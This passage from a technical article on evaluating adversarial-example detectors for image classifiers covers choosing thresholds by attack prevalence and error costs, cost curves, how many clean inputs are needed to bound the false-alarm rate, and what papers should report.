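If one input in a thousand is an attack and a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the required slope is 999/100, or about 10. The first segment is steeper than that and the second is not, so the operator should choose an FPR of 1%. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much, the required slope is about 1 and the best of these thresholds has an FPR of 10%. If it costs only 10 times as much, the required slope is about 100, and flagging nothing is cheaper than any of these thresholds. (This counts every altered image that the detector accepts as a miss, even if the classifier labels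 it correctly.)

The required slope depends only on the product of the odds of an attack and the cost ratio c_M/c_F. Making attacks ten times as common therefore has almost the same effect as making a missed attack ten times as costly. An operator who is unsure of both the odds and the cost ratio can estimate a range for their product and look for a threshold that does well over most of that range.

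### Cost curves

Slopes are hard to judge by eye, and Drummond and Holte consider this a serious weakness of ROC plots. Their cost curves put prevalence, π, on the horizontal axis and, when both kinds of error are weighted equally, the error rate on the vertical axis. Each threshold becomes a straight line from the FPR at π = 0 to 1 − TPR at π = 1. The lowest line at any value of π shows the best threshold for that rate of attack.

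We can draw the same kind of plot for a whole system by using its errors on clean and altered images as the two ends of each line. Here are the lines for the system by Yun and colleagues under FGSM:

| Setting | Error rate if no input is an attack | Error rate if every input is an attack | Rates of attack at which this setting is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 7.5% | 74.3% | below 1.6% |
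| FPR of 1% | 8.2% | 28.6% | 1.6% to 14% |
| FPR of 5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 14% to 41% |
| FPR of 10% | 15.4% | 2.7% | 41% to 76% |

Above 76%, thresholds with even higher FPRs do better. An operator who expects attacks to make up between 2% and 10% of inputs doesn't need a more precise estimate, because the same threshold is best across that range. The table also shows that an FPR of 5%, the usual choice in papers on detectors, minimises errors only when attacks are very common. If being fooled is more harmful than rejecting a good image, all the boundaries shift to lower attack rates.

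Drummond and Holte stress that the horizontal axis shows prevalence in deployment, which may differ from prevalence in the training and test data. Their example is a well-known dataset for recognising certain sites in DNA. Half of its examples are positive, but in real DNA the ratio of positives to negatives is about 1 to 20.

If the operator doesn't know what π will be, Yun and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold with the highest product of clean and robust accuracy, because overall accuracy can never fall below that product. For FGSM, this threshold gives an FPR of 10% and a product of 84.60% × 97.26%, or 82.28%.

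Overall accuracy is a weighted average of clean and robust accuracy, so it can't fall below the smaller of the two. This is a better lower bound than their product, which is never larger. The smaller of the two is 84.60% at an FPR of 10% but 88.53% at an FPR of 5%. An operator who wants the highest guaranteed accuracy whatever the rate of attack should therefore choose the threshold with an FPR of 5%, not the one that maximizes the product.

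Such a guarantee protects against the unlikely case where almost every input is an attack, but it lowers accuracy when attacks are rare. When π is at most 1%, the FPR of 1% that Yun and colleagues recommend keeps overall accuracy at 91.57% or more, whereas using no detector would keep it at 91.82% or more, again counting both kinds of error equally.

### How many clean inputs a claim requires

Suppose a group tests a detector on 2,500 clean inputs and 500 adversarial examples, as Devos and colleagues did for most of their datasets. At the chosen threshold, the detector catches 475 of the adversarial examples, a TPR of 0.95. The group wants to claim that half of the detector's alarms will be correct when one input in a thousand is an attack.

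As the previous section showed, this requires an FPR of at most 0.00095. A detector that only just met this requirement would raise an average of 2.4 false alarms in 2,500 clean inputs. The claim therefore depends on whether the test produced one false alarm or four, which is largely luck.

A detector that raises no false alarms on 2,500 clean inputs could still have an FPR high enough that most of its alarms would be false. If the true FPR is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms is (1 − f)^2,500. This chance is 5% when f is 0.0012, so zero false alarms gives a 95% upper bound on the FPR of about 0.12%. At that FPR, only 44% of alarms would be true. An AUC of 0.99, or even 1, would not lower this bound, because it comes from the same 2,500 clean inputs.

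The next table shows the lowest precision that is compatible with zero false alarms, using these upper bounds and a TPR of 0.95:

| Prevalence | No false alarms in 2,500 clean inputs | No false alarms in 20,000 | No false alarms in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 98% | more than 99% |
| 0.1% | 44% | 86% | more than 99% |
| 0.01% | 7% | 39% | 97% |
| 0.001% | 0.8% | 6% | 76% |

The TPR is also uncertain, but this matters much less. With 475 of 500 adversarial examples caught, the 95% interval runs from about 93% to 97%, and varying the TPR within that range changes precision by less than two percentage points.

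A test on about 3,150 clean inputs with no false alarms would be enough to support the group's claim. But a detector with half the permitted FPR would have only a 22% chance of passing that test. With 20,000 clean inputs, up to 11 false alarms would still support the claim, and that detector would pass about 75% of the time.

The group must also choose the threshold on different clean inputs from those it uses to measure the FPR. If it adjusts the threshold until the false alarms in the test set disappear, their absence is very little evidence that the FPR will be low on new inputs. Yun and colleagues divided the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in half, set the threshold for an FPR of 5% on one half and measured the FPR on the other. The detector flagged 279 of the 5,000 images in the second half, or 5.58%, with a 95% interval from 4.98% to 6.25%.

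A much lower FPR also requires more data for setting the threshold. Their rule sets the threshold at a high-ranking score from n clean images and can't guarantee an FPR below 1/(n + 1). Moitra and colleagues set their threshold from 200 images. Even if they used the highest score, the expected FPR would be about 0.5%, five times what the group's claim allows.

For an FPR of 0.095%, the rule needs at least about 1,050 images, and with that many the threshold is the highest score among them. This gives the right FPR on average over many such samples, but in roughly one sample in seven the true FPR would be more than twice the target.

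All of these intervals assume that clean inputs in deployment resemble those in the test. With the threshold set for an FPR of 5% on ordinary images, Yun and colleagues' detector flagged 35% of clean images with added random noise and 79% of pixelated ones. Changes in brightness and contrast had almost no effect. Resetting the threshold on images with the same distortion brought the FPR back to between 4.5% and 5.4% in every case.

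### Rates of attack in practice

Network security gives some indication of how low a prevalence a report should consider. *Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification*, mostly by researchers at the networking company Cisco, states that the malicious classes of interest often have a prevalence of one in 100,000 or lower. Most network logs record ordinary traffic, and among the malicious ones, minor nuisances such as aggressive advertising far outnumber serious attacks.

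These figures concern malicious network activity, not inputs altered to fool a classifier, and we can't assume the two are equally common. A public service that anyone can query thousands of times may attract many more attempts than an internal system. But the figures are a good reason to extend the range of prevalences down to at least 0.001%. At that rate, the FPR would have to be below about one in 100,000 for half of the alarms to be true. Supporting a claim that a detector's FPR is this low would take more than 300,000 clean inputs without a false alarm.

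Few research datasets are that large, but an operator may see as many inputs in a day. The operator can also learn a good deal from this traffic without labelling it. The share of all inputs that the detector flags is

π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR,

so when attacks are rare, the FPR can't be much higher than the share flagged. If the detector flags 1,200 of a million live inputs, the FPR on that traffic is at most about 0.12%, whatever its TPR is. A laboratory test on 2,500 clean inputs could reach the same bound only by producing no false alarms at all.

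An operator can estimate the precision directly by checking a random sample of the flagged inputs. If 20 of 200 are attacks, about 10% of alarms are true at the current rate of attack, π, which the operator doesn't need to estimate separately. This works only if someone can recognise an attack on inspection, which may be difficult when the alteration is invisible. It also doesn't measure how many attacks the detector missed, so the operator still needs a TPR from tests with known attacks.

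### What to report

A paper that gives the following lets an operator judge a detector for almost any rate of attack:

- The number of clean inputs and the number of adversarial examples for each attack. These counts determine how precise the results are, and the ratio between them doesn't.
- The AUC for each attack separately, with a confidence interval. An operator can weight the separate figures by the attacks they expect, but can't recover them from an average.
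- The success rate of each attack and what happened to the failed attempts. Leaving failures out or counting them as positives can move the same detector's AUC from nearly 1 to nearly 0.5.
- The TPR at FPRs of 5%, 1% and 0.1%, or as low as the number of clean inputs allows, together with the number of false alarms at each threshold. Different clean inputs should determine the threshold, since otherwise the FPR will look too low.
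- Precision over a stated range of π, for example from 10% down to 0.001%, calculated from the upper bound on the FPR as well as the measured value. This shows at what rate of attack the false alarms take over, and whether the test was large enough to tell.
- The same results against an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to evade it. For Yun and colleagues' detector, such an attacker reduced robust accuracy from 99% to less than 24% at the same FPR.
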